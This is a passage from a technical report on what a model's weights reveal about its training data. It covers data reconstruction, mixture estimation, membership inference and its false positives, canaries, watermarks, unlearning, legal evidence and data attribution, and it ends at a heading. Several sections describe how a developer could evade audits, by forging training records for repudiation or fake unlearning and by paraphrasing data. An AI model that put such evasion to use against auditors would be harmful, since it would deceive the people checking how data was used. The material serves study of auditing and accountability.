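The Wikipedia passages trained a classifier fairly similar to the one trained on the AG News articles, even though the passages were not news. The method finds equivalent data, which has much the same effect on a model as the original. Similarly, someone could find equivalent targets for the one-weight model and reproduce its final weight exactly without finding either of the original targets. Wynne's theorem suggests that searches that match gradients have the same limit.

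Morris and colleagues also measured how far the selected text was from the true data in meaning. For AG News, the distance was 1.07 for their selection and 1.11 for random passages. In a separate check, even true examples had a distance of 0.685. Choosing the passages with the lowest perplexity gave a slightly smaller distance, 1.06, but a classifier trained on them reached only 63%, so text that is closer in meaning to the true data can still be a worse substitute for it in training.

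Comparing weights accounts for only 15 points of the 80% accuracy. Training on randomly chosen passages labeled by the fine-tuned model, which is a form of distillation, already gave 65%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the full method gave a perplexity of 2.61, barely better than the 2.63 from simply choosing low-perplexity text. For the 3-billion-weight model, the full method gave 2.30 and the simpler method 2.76.

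The results also depend on the pool. When it contained only film reviews, the AG News classifier reached just 36% with one collection and 55% with another. The selection came closer to the original data as the pool's share of true fine-tuning data grew, so the method might help locate leaked data.

Equivalent data is useful to a competitor who wants to copy a model's abilities, but much less useful to a novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on a particular book. An equivalent dataset may not contain the book even if the original training data did.

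### Estimating the mixture

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, try to recover only the proportions of the fine-tuning data. They also start from a base model and its fine-tuned descendant. Checkpoints from the run between them would help, but developers rarely publish these, so the method blends the two sets of weights to imitate them:

w(α) = (1 − α) × w(base) + α × w(fine-tuned).

Huang and colleagues use 15 values of α between 0 and 1. At each blend, they take sample texts from every category that might have been in the data and compute how strongly a training step on each text would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model. The push should tend to be stronger for categories that made up more of the data. A small network takes the average push for each category at each blend and estimates each category's share of the data. To train this network, the investigator has to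 fine-tune further copies of the base model on known mixtures.

The experiments used two small language models, BERT and GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples at a time from four text datasets. These are the average errors in the estimated shares:

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Testing examples one by one and counting | 0.063 | 0.141 |
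| WARP with a fixed formula instead of a trained network | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

An error of 0.046 means that the estimated shares were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. This is a good result for BERT, but for GPT-2 the method's error was only about a third lower than that of guessing equal shares. The results behind these averages also varied, and counting individual examples gave lower errors than WARP in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. However, Huang and colleagues had tuned the counting method's threshold to maximise its accuracy, which would be hard for an outsider to do.

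Blended checkpoints worked better than real ones. With checkpoints from the actual runs, the errors rose to 0.074 for BERT and 0.121 for GPT-2. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the real path is noisier than the straight line that the blended checkpoints follow. The method can therefore estimate what the data contained without reconstructing the path that training took.

The method assumes that the investigator has the base weights, a complete list of the categories, and the ability to draw samples from the same source as the developer. In these experiments the categories were labels within a single dataset, such as sports and business news, not separate sources such as code and medical papers. Huang and colleagues leave large models, which usually go through several stages of fine-tuning, to future work.

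*Diff Mining* (2026) requires less knowledge of the data but is designed to give a coarser description. In many contexts, it subtracts the base model's score for each possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score to characterise what the model learned from fine-tuning.

### Detail, model size and prior knowledge

The experiments differ as much in what the investigator already had as in what came back:

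| Study | What came back | Size of model | What the investigator already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzaglo and colleagues | Recognisable copies of 40 to 101 of 500 images | About 4 million weights | Range of pixel values |
| Iurada and colleagues | Close copies of all 100 images | About 380 million weights | Starting weights of the last layer, scale of the images |
| Morris and colleagues | 1,000 substitute texts | 355 million to 3 billion weights | Base model, pool of public text |
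| Huang and colleagues | Shares of 3 to 10 categories | Just over 100 million weights | Base model, list of categories, samples from the same source |

The second row shows that exact recovery is possible even from a large network. That network had more weights than GPT-2 medium, but it had trained on only 100 images. The ratio of weights to training data matters more than size, and it is much higher for a short fine-tuning run than for a language model's original training.

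Some training data can be recovered exactly from language models as well as image classifiers. Haim and colleagues and Morris and colleagues both note that other researchers have extracted individual training passages from language models by prompting them to continue a text. This works only for passages the model can reproduce, so failing to extract a passage does not show that it was absent from the training data.

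## Can anyone prove that particular data was, or was not, used?

In a typical dispute about training data, a novelist, newspaper or patient says that a developer trained a model on their material. The developer either denies this or says that it has since removed the material's influence from the model. Both need evidence that would convince an outsider such as a judge, and for most material the weights alone don't provide it.

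### False positives

Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, so in the simplest membership test, the accuser computes the model's loss on the disputed text and concludes that the text was in the training data if the loss is below some threshold. However, predictable texts have a low loss in almost any model, so more careful tests use a reference model, as Alice did. Ideally, the reference model was trained on the same data except the disputed text.

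A text from the training data is called a member. A test's true positive rate is the share of members it detects, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly flags as members. A stricter threshold lowers both rates. Someone who accuses a developer of training on particular data needs a low false positive rate, because otherwise the developer can call the result a coincidence. The accuser also needs a way to show that the rate is low.

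Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that for ordinary texts and large commercial models, nobody can show this. Their argument has four steps:

1. To prove that a developer used a text, the accuser must show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the developer had left the text out.
2. That probability is a false positive rate, taken over the models the developer might have trained on the same data without the text.
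3. The accuser can't train such models, because this would take the rest of the dataset, the exact training procedure and an enormous amount of computing power.
4. The substitutes that researchers have proposed for those models give the wrong false positive rate.

The most common substitute is to count false positives on other texts that the model certainly never saw. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example of how this fails. Suppose that half of all training runs without the disputed text would produce a model with a loss of 0 on it, and the other half a loss of 1. On every other unused text, the loss is always 1. An accuser who treats a loss below 0.5 as proof of use will find no false positives among the other texts, but the false positive rate for the disputed text is 50%.

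Texts that were certainly not in the training data tend to be newer than the disputed one and mention newer events. A model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. Some researchers therefore compare papers from the month before a model's data cutoff with papers from the month after. This removes most of the difference in age, but it works only for material published close to the cutoff. The developer may also have collected its papers long before the cutoff, in which case none of the compared papers were in the training data.

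Another proposal compares a published article with the author's unpublished drafts. Final versions usually differ from drafts in quality, and publication also changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its data, the model would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because it was also trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries. To measure the false positive rate correctly, someone would have to rewrite all that material around Leo Osborne and retrain the model.

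### Repeating a run without the documents

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that Zhang and colleagues consider impossible for commercial models, but for one openly documented model, OLMo 2 1B. The researchers reran the last 50 billion tokens of its base training in the original order, but replaced about 0.2% of the chunks of text with new documents. They had sorted candidate documents into 7,814 pairs of similar length, source and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair to include. The officially released model, which was not trained on any of the candidates, served as the comparison.

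The main results cover 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents. One document from each pair was added to the training data once, and its probability rose by about 2% per token on average relative to its partner. The effect varied so much between documents that this average was of little use for judging any one of them. With the released model as the reference, a standard test at a 1% false positive rate detected 3.8% of the added documents, and a refined version detected 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each source raised these rates to 16.5% for the standard test and 31.4% for the refined one. Tests without a reference model did little better than guessing.

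The experiment also confirmed that training on related material can make a test wrongly suggest that a document was used. Papers from the arXiv repository that the researchers never inserted became about 4% more probable per token, presumably because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. This increase was larger than the additional increase from inserting a particular paper. An accuser who saw only the 4% increase could easily mistake it for proof that a paper was used.

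A judge who knows a test's false positive rate still can't work out how likely an accusation is to be right without knowing what share of the suspected documents are members. Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 suspected documents are members. At the basic test's rates, it flags 190 of the members and 50 of the others, so 79% of its accusations are correct. If only 1,000 of the documents are members, it flags 38 of them and 90 others, so 30% of its accusations are correct. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits the expected share of accusations that are wrong. The method assumes that the accuser has other data from the same distribution as the developer's private training set, but Zhang and colleagues say that accusers don't usually have such data.

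Collections of documents give much stronger evidence than single ones. Banaei and colleagues found that 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the data, at a 5% false positive rate. It took 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the public checkpoint from before the final stage. Most of the signal remained after the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot. A newspaper with thousands of articles therefore has a far better chance of proving use than a poet with one poem, provided that it also has comparable articles that the developer certainly didn't use. Real archives seldom include such articles, let alone ones that were randomly chosen to be withheld.

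### Evidence that owners can plant or extract

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof, and two of them require the owner to act before publication. One is to insert a random string, called a canary. For example, a news site could give each article a random nine-digit number. Later it computes the model's loss on the true number and on the alternatives, and ranks them. If the model never saw the true number, that number is just one of N equally likely choices, so the probability that it ranks among the best k is at most

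k / N.

There are a billion nine-digit numbers. If the site decides in advance to count a rank in the top 1,000 as proof, the false positive rate is at most one in a million. The test requires no retraining, because the randomness comes from the owner's choice and not from the training run. Alice's shuffled data order gave her an exact p-value for the same reason.

The bound holds only if the number had no effect on anything else in the training data. If other sites copied the article with its number, the model may have learned the number from them. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest hiding a meaningless string in the page's code, where only web crawlers would pick it up. But developers who strip hidden or random-looking text would remove the string, and a string that appears only once may affect the model too little to be detected. In the OLMo experiment, most documents became detectable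 at a 1% false positive rate only after four to eight exposures.

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes a scheme with less conspicuous canaries, including code patterns and unusual phrases. In one configuration, a positive result was 73 times as likely for a model trained on the canaries as for one that was not. This figure comes from simulations based on earlier studies, so it is a target not yet confirmed on real models.

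Watermarks, the other kind of planted evidence, spread the random choice over a whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and a language model writes or rewrites the text with a slight preference for green ones. A model that trains on enough of this text learns the preference. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green words when about 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of this happening by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. They report that the learned preference is detectable with high confidence even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

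The remaining kind of proof is verbatim extraction, the only kind available to an owner who planted nothing. If a short prompt makes a model produce a long passage word for word, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a passage has 50 tokens and each had two plausible options, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, continuations, so even after a million prompts the rate is about one in a billion. The estimate simplifies by treating all continuations as equally likely, and it fails for predictable text, such as "5 6 7 8" after "1 2 3 4".

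Extraction shows that the model learned the passage from some copy, but that copy may have been a quotation on another site. A summary of a book is much weaker evidence than a passage from it. Authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but Zhang and colleagues reply that a model could learn to do this from a Wikipedia page.

### Lookalikes and paraphrases

Membership tests also have trouble distinguishing training data from very similar data. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial in which an auditor presents a list of images that a company supposedly trained on, along with a test that has a very low false positive rate. The company then finds similar images that everyone agrees it never used, for example because they appeared after training, and asks the judge to run the auditor's test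 on them.

Rezaei and Liu took the company's role in experiments with small image classifiers. One test had a false positive rate of 0.003% on the auditor's data. On the most similar images from another public collection, the rate was roughly 5%, about 1,800 times higher. When they instead altered unused images slightly so that the classifier processed them like the listed ones, one test's false positive rate rose more than 5,000-fold. Other tests got only slightly worse, though several had high false positive rates to begin with. The company can find the lookalikes using its own model and the auditor's list, without knowing how the auditor's test works.

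Rezaei and Liu conclude that these tests can identify a type of image that the model has memorised, but not which image of that type was in the data. They compare this with DNA evidence, where analysts calculate the probability of a chance match within the relevant population rather than across all of humanity. Their finding weakens a claim that a company trained on one particular photograph much more than a claim that it trained on someone's face, since any photograph of that person would support the second claim.

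A developer who expects an accusation can also rewrite texts before training on them. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) had language models paraphrase documents while preserving their meaning and structure. They then fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on the paraphrases and applied nine membership tests to the original documents. The tests had some success when the model trained on the originals and much less when it trained on the paraphrases, although some signal remained in certain settings. The researchers consider membership tests too fragile to be the sole evidence in a copyright case.

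### Training the suspect model further

The tests so far leave the model unchanged. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) train the model further to get more information from its weights. They give it the beginning of a disputed text and have it write many continuations. A program rewards each continuation for its similarity to the closest match in a pool containing the true ending and endings from other texts. After some training on these rewards, the model tends to reproduce the true ending better if the text was in its original training data.

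They report results as the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 50%:

| Members and non-members | New method | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles, in versions from before and after the cutoff | 60.6% | 54.3% |
| Books, and books published after 2023 | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| arXiv papers in the training data, and later papers | 92.4% | 81.5% |

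The new method scored highest in every test, which suggests that fixed outputs don't reveal everything the weights contain about the data. But its scores were lowest for the Wikipedia articles, where the researchers had taken the most care to make members and non-members alike. Some of the success with books and papers may come from differences in date, as Zhang and colleagues would predict. The highest score, 98.4%, was for detecting that a model had trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. The non-members in that test came from a different teacher, Google's Gemini, so the score may partly reflect differences in style between R1 and Gemini.

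These percentages also don't measure false positive rates. In the OLMo experiment, the basic test scored 76.7% on the same measure but detected only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Yin and colleagues have considerably improved the search for suspicious texts, but an accuser would still have to show how often the method is wrong about texts like the disputed one.

### How a developer could deny the claim

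A developer can answer a claim that a particular example was in the training data with a forged training record. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) calls this a proof of repudiation. To forge the record, the developer swaps out every batch in the real run's log that contains the disputed example. The new log supports the claim that the developer could have obtained practically the same model without the example.

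Kong and colleagues reduced the computation enough to prepare repudiations for an entire dataset, partly by reusing the same substitute batches for many examples. They counted a repudiation as valid if the resulting weights stayed close to the originals and membership tests gave the same results for both. By this standard, they could repudiate at least 98.8% of the examples in a dataset of handwritten digits and 87.8% in one of small colour photographs.

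The method fails for outliers. In a simple classifier, an example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so no other example can replace one whose input points in a direction that none of the others share. This limits the defence, because Rezaei and Liu observed that the training examples identified by membership tests in common datasets are often outliers. A developer can most easily repudiate ordinary examples, which accusers already have trouble identifying.

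Even a perfect repudiation would show only that the model could have been trained without the example. That possibility doesn't cancel the evidence from a membership test with a known false positive rate, which bears on which history is more probable. The developer also found the substitute batches by starting from a run that used the example, and an honest run without it would be very unlikely to pass through the same checkpoints.

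In practice, a careful checker could reject most forged training records, because the existing forgeries that Suliman and colleagues measured had large errors. But the checker needs a record to replay. An accuser who has only the final weights and a bare denial has no batches to check.

### Claims of deletion

The same problem arises with unlearning, when someone asks a developer to remove their data and the developer says it has done so. The most reliable method, called exact unlearning, is to retrain the model from scratch without the data. To save computation, a developer can divide the data into parts in advance and train a separate model on each, so that a request requires retraining only one of them. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights to try to bring them close to what retraining would have produced.

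Thudi and colleagues object to any definition of unlearning based only on the final weights. If the same weights could have come from data with or without a given example, they count as both "unlearned" and "not unlearned". A developer could then leave the model unchanged, forge a training record that omits the example and claim to have unlearned it. They compare the model to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants theirs back, the builder can return the unused brick without changing the castle. A dishonest builder could also paint another brick to look like the one in the castle and return that instead.

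They conclude that only the procedure can be audited. The developer has to choose one that would remove the example's effect, then provide evidence that it followed the procedure correctly. The cryptographic system *zkUnlearner* is meant to provide such evidence.

Current forgeries contain detectable errors, which weakens the practical side of Thudi and colleagues' argument. Their conclusion still holds, because measuring those errors requires checking a record of the procedure.

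### Unlearning depends on the order of training

Approximate unlearning also poses a problem when everyone is honest. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that use only the data to be forgotten, because revisiting the rest takes too much computation for large models. The basic method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on this data. The usual goal is retrain equivalence, meaning that the model makes the same predictions as one retrained without the data.

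The one-weight model shows what goes wrong. With the learning rate of 0.5 used earlier, training on the targets 1 and 3 leads to 1.75 or 1.25, depending on the order. To unlearn the target 3, each step of gradient ascent moves the weight away from 3, multiplying its distance by 1.5:

| Training order | Before unlearning | After 1 step | After 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 3 | 1.75 | 1.125 | 0.1875 |
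| 3, then 1 | 1.25 | 0.375 | −0.9375 |

Retraining from 0 on the target 1 alone would give 0.5. One model comes closest to 0.5 after two steps and the other after one, so someone who doesn't know the order can't tell when to stop. The gap between the two models also grows by half at every step.

Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear models with more weights than examples. Two models train on datasets A and B in opposite orders, and each stage includes a penalty for moving far from the weights at its start. Both then unlearn the same data by gradient ascent. After some number of steps, the average squared difference between their predictions is at least

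C × (1 + ρ)^(2t),

where t counts the unlearning steps, and C and ρ are positive constants that depend on the data and on how far apart the models began. In the one-weight example, ρ is 0.5. Since the difference grows exponentially, at most one of the models can remain close to the retrained one.

An exponential bound gives little information about the first few steps, and developers avoid long runs of gradient ascent because these ruin a model. Yu and colleagues therefore tested short runs on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 billion to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model in four stages: following instructions, facts about fictional authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, with the refusal stage first, second, third or last, and then had every version unlearn the refusals in the same way.

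The results depended heavily on the order of training, so the speed of forgetting is a trace of that order. For the Llama model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the log probability of refusals by 14.9 when the refusal stage had come first, but by only 2.9 when it had come last. For the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on accuracy in a mathematics test differed by more than 20% between orders. Across three unlearning methods and five models, refusals learned last were the hardest to remove in 13 of 15 cases.

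The training order also affected how thoroughly a model forgot. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a model on two phrasings of each unsafe answer and then had it unlearn one of them. The other phrasing also faded under two of the six training orders, but under the other four the model forgot only the phrasing it was made to unlearn.

Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method that uses only the data to be forgotten and ignores how the model was trained can't achieve retrain equivalence for every model. A developer therefore can't cite such a method's success on one model as proof that it worked on another with a different training history. The result doesn't cover methods that revisit the remaining data or prepare for deletion during training.

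### Certifying outputs instead

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, propose abandoning comparisons with a retrained model, partly because of forging and partly because similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour. For example, if a model computes a × b × x and a is 1,000, changing b by 0.001 changes the output by x. They also flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five standard image classifiers. This changed the weights by at most 2% overall, but accuracy fell by 12% to 82%.

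They also argue that a retrained model is a poor standard, because it may still do what the complainant objects to. They prompted an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, and it drew a recognisable SpongeBob SquarePants. Deleting data can't fix this, because the training set had no unlicensed pictures of the character to delete.

Their alternative sets two targets for the finished model. On the kind of input it should still handle, its outputs must be acceptable with probability at least 1 − α. On the kind it should forget, its outputs must be unacceptable under the same grading rule with probability at least β. Unacceptable here means that the model fails to produce what it was supposed to forget. The developer chooses the grading rule, which might check for a person's address or for copyrighted text, and may meet the targets by any means, including filters.

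An outsider can check a promise about how often a chatbot reveals private information without seeing its weights or a training record. Suppose a developer promises that a chatbot reveals someone's address in at most 1% of conversations of a certain kind. If an auditor samples 299 such conversations and finds no leak, the promise holds with 95% confidence, because a chatbot that leaked more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing. That confidence applies only to conversations like the sampled ones. Someone trying to extract the address will ask different questions, and Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that such probing can break the guarantee.

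The proposal also no longer addresses whether particular data was used. A developer could train on a stolen manuscript and pass every test as long as the model never reproduced it. Alkhatib and colleagues say they would prefer a model that trained on someone's data but provably keeps it private to one that never trained on the data but may reveal it anyway. Many people whose data is at stake would agree, but someone who objects to the use itself would not. Alkhatib and colleagues recommend separate work on preventing anyone from recovering training data from the weights.

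### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, and Californian law provides a similar right. Alkhatib and colleagues note that these rights concern how an organisation processes data, so a guarantee about a model's outputs may not satisfy them. A developer who wants to show compliance needs evidence of what it did with the data, much like the audit of procedures that Thudi and colleagues recommend.

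The EU's AI Act requires less detail. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content that describes its sources but need not list every work. An outsider testing such a summary against the weights would check whether it omits a whole source. Statistical tests are strongest on collections of this kind, but the outsider still needs comparable texts that the developer did not use.

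Copyright suits often concern particular works. According to Zhang and colleagues, plaintiffs such as the *New York Times* typically show that a model reproduces their material, which is stronger evidence than a membership test. Under a 1993 Supreme Court decision, US courts require technical evidence to be reliable before they admit it. Ertan and colleagues argue that a test fails this requirement if the accused can defeat it by paraphrasing.

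In a US civil case, the claimant generally has to show only that a fact is more likely than not, so evidence need not be conclusive. In the earlier example with 10,000 documents, a positive result meets this standard if half of the suspected documents were in the data, because 79% of accusations are then correct. If only a tenth were, 30% of accusations are correct and the result falls short. If the simulated canary scheme's ratio of 73 to 1 held for real models, a positive result would meet the standard in both situations, with about 99% and 89% of accusations correct. For an ordinary membership test, the verdict could depend on the share of suspected documents assumed to be in the data, which a judge would have to estimate from other evidence about how the developer collected its data.

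Company records can prove more directly whether particular data was used. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US federal court ruled in 2025 that training on books did not infringe copyright. Ertan and colleagues point out that the court relied entirely on documents and the company's own admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model. They expect such analysis to matter more when the developer admits nothing.

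Analyzing a model's weights cannot establish some facts that matter in court, such as whether a developer scanned a purchased copy of a book or downloaded the identical text from a pirate site. If everything else about the training is the same, both histories produce exactly the same weights, and a court can tell them apart only through records or witnesses.

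## Can a behaviour be traced to the training data that caused it?

A document can be in a model's training data without causing anything the model does. Suppose a chatbot tells users that a certain bridge opened in 1931, when it really opened in 1913, and the developer's records show that a web page with the wrong date was in the training data. The page may be to blame, but the chatbot could also have learned the date from another page or made it up. Researchers call the task of estimating which training examples a behaviour depends on data attribution. It involves three claims that are easy to confuse:

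- the page was in the training data;
- the chatbot would behave differently if the developer had removed the page and trained again;
- the present weights are sensitive to the page, so that a little more training on it would change the behaviour.

The membership tests in the previous section can support the claim that the page was in the data, but not the other two claims. A model's weights can also be very sensitive to a page the model was never trained on, so sensitivity to a page doesn't show that the page was in the data.

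### Removing an example and retraining

The most direct way to test whether an example mattered is leave-one-out retraining, which means training again on everything except that example. To compare the results, an investigator needs a query, a number m that measures the behaviour, such as the probability that the chatbot says "1931". Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define the influence of an example z as

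m(weights trained on all the data) − m(weights trained on all the data except z).

If the one-weight model trains on the targets 1, 3 and 5 until its gradient is zero, the weight settles at their mean, 3. Without the 5 it settles at 2, so the 5 has an influence of 1 on the weight.

Testing every example this way takes one retraining per example. Influence functions are a shortcut that estimates the result from a single trained model:

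m(without z) − m(with z) ≈ (1/n) × ∇m(w) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w, z).

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient of the example, ∇ℓ(w, z), gives the direction and strength of the example's push on the weights. When training has converged, the pushes of all n examples cancel out, so removing one leaves the rest unbalanced. The inverse curvature, H⁻¹, converts this imbalance into a movement of the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss is flatter. The gradient of the query, ∇m(w), converts the movement into a change in the behaviour.

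In the example with three targets, the curvature is 1 and the gradient of the 5 at w = 3 is −2, so the formula predicts that removing the 5 will move the weight by −2/3, to about 2.33. The weight actually moves to 2. The formula is off because it extrapolates from the effect of making the example count slightly less in training. The error shrinks as the dataset grows, and with 1,000 targets the prediction would be 99.9% of the true change.

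Large networks pose two harder problems. First, the curvature H is a table with a row and a column for every weight, so for OPEN-1B it would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Practical methods only approximate it, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that researchers have used such approximations on a language model with 52 billion weights. Second, the usual derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it, which is not true of neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues justify influence functions differently, by proving that for long enough training they approximate the result of tracking an example's effect through every step of the run.

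### What the final weights can show

Tracking an example through every step requires the steps. Without them, the effect of removing an example isn't identifiable, even for someone who knows that the example was in the data. An earlier section gave two runs of the one-weight model that start at 0 and end at 1.75. Both include the target 3, but skipping the step on that target has different effects:

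| Targets | Final weight | Final weight without the 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 3 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| 3, then 2 | 1.75 | 1 |

No method that uses only the final weight and the 3 can give both answers. Knowing the whole dataset isn't always enough either. A run that starts at 2 and trains on 3 and then 1 uses the same data as the first run in the table. It also ends at 1.75, but without the 3 it would end at 1.5.

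Sensitivity, by contrast, does not depend on the training history. One more training step on the target 3 moves the weight from 1.75 to 2.375 in all these cases. An investigator who has the final model, but not the training algorithm or the checkpoints, can therefore measure only sensitivity.

The natural standard for tracing a behaviour to a training example is to continue training from the final weights, once with the example and once without it, and compare the results. Developers usually stop before training has settled, so further training would change the model even without the example, and the investigator has to subtract that change. The order of the examples also affects the result, so the investigator has to average over many random orders.

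Sensitivity can be misleading about causes. If the one-weight model trains on the target 3 until its weight reaches 3, more training on that target doesn't change the weight, even though that target is the only reason the weight is 3.

Further training takes a lot of computation, so researchers have checked how well less demanding gradient methods predict its results. They used small networks for tabular data, the image classifier ResNet-9, and BERT fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. For each model, they left out 50 or 100 examples one at a time and averaged the effects over 100 random orders. This took about 1,000 GPU-hours for BERT alone. They computed the cosine similarity between the true and predicted effects, which is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones.

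The simplest method multiplies the query's gradient by the example's gradient and ignores curvature. It was among the closest matches after a little further training, but usually matched less well as training continued. Influence functions that model the curvature more fully gave steadier results but never reached as high a similarity. DataInf, which approximately corrects for curvature, gave almost the same scores as the simplest method, with a similarity typically above 0.95. All the methods did much worse on the photographs and film reviews than on the tables.

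Further training can still help find bad data. The researchers flipped the labels of a fifth of the examples studied and scored each example by its effect in one further training pass. For film reviews, a randomly chosen mislabelled example outranked a correctly labelled one 99.5% of the time. The figures were 75.8% for credit records and 62.7% for census records, compared with 50% for guessing.

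But sensitivity can be a very poor predictor of what retraining would do. For two small tabular datasets, the researchers also retrained from scratch, leaving out one example at a time, and the gradient methods' scores were nearly uncorrelated with the results. An investigator who reports such a score as the effect of removing an example may be wrong.

### When two documents are each enough

Leave-one-out retraining has its own flaw, which would remain even if retraining took no compute. Suppose two web pages, A and B, both give the wrong date for the bridge. In the one-weight model, let the weight start at 0 and the learning rate be 0.5. Each page is a training example with a target of 3, and the chatbot gives the wrong date whenever the weight is above 1.

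| Pages in the data | Final weight | Wrong date? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.25 | Yes |
| A only | 1.5 | Yes |
| B only | 1.5 | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | No |

Suppose either of two training pages is enough to cause a model's error, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Removing only one page leaves the error in place, so by the leave-one-out standard neither page caused it, even though the error disappears when both are removed.

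A complete training record doesn't solve the problem. With a learning rate of 1, page A would take the weight straight to 3, and page B would then have a gradient of zero. The record would show that A caused the whole change, but if A had been missing, B would have caused the same change. Because of this effect, called preemption, knowing which page changed the weights doesn't establish which page the behaviour depends on.

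*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes both problems in research on which components inside a network produce a behaviour. Switching off one component at a time misses those that have backups, and only testing every combination guarantees finding the whole mechanism. Testing every combination of training documents is infeasible, since a million documents form about 500 billion pairs alone. An investigator can more realistically group the documents that make the same claim and remove the whole group, but this works only if the investigator recognises which documents belong in it.

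Redundancy also makes rankings of individual examples unstable. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied tabular models trained on synthetic tasks and compared attribution scores across seeds and checkpoints. For influence functions, stability was 0.85 for individual tasks and 0.91 when tasks were grouped by the mechanism that generated them. Grouping raised stability by 0.02 to 0.06 for three other methods. These small gains probably occur because similar tasks can swap ranks without affecting their group's total.

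Larger datasets make the effect of any single example smaller. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) measured how much generated images changed when training data was left out, and found that the changes shrank steadily as the training set grew. Extrapolating to 100 million training images suggests that the change would be practically invisible. In a model trained on that many images, there may be no single training image that caused a given picture, although the dataset as a whole shaped it.

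### How much depends on the seed

Retraining on the same data with a different seed gives a different model, and this variation can hide the effect of removing an example. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network twice on handwritten digits, swapping only the positions of two images from the same class in the training order. One image received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. They warn that the same example may look critical in one run and irrelevant in another.

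Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this noise by retraining models on many random subsets of their data, with several seeds for each subset. They divided the variance caused by the seed by the variance caused by the choice of subset. The ratio was 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 3.43 for an image classifier, so only the classifier varied more with the seed than with the choice of subset.

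This limits how well any attribution method can appear to perform. If λ is the noise ratio and R is the number of seeds averaged for each subset, the measured correlation between predictions and results is the true correlation divided by

√(1 + λ/R).

With λ = 3.43, a method that perfectly predicted the average effect of the data would have a correlation of only 0.48 with single retrainings and 0.77 with averages of five retrainings. Attribution scores are also noisy, because they depend on the particular trained model used to compute them. Vary and colleagues show how to estimate and correct for both kinds of noise.

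Removing one example has a much smaller effect than choosing a different subset, so noise from retraining is a worse problem when measuring the effect of a single example. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that this noise often overshadows the effect, and describes a standard that averages over many seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to test just 50 examples with 50 seeds, since each seed required one run on the full data and 50 runs with one example missing.

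The average effect of removing a training example can also hide how much that effect varies between runs. Panda and colleagues imagine two suspect examples. Removing one always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the other raises it by 1 point, but only in a tenth of runs. The average effect is the same, but a developer who plans to retrain once should remove the first, while one who plans to train many models and keep the best should remove the second. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary far more between runs.

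Panda and colleagues propose treating influence as a statistical test, in which an example is influential if one can tell from the results of training whether it was included. This is essentially membership inference applied to one behaviour. They estimated influence within a single training run of Llama-3.1-8B and could reliably identify planted examples that steered the model's opinions.

### Asking about one particular model

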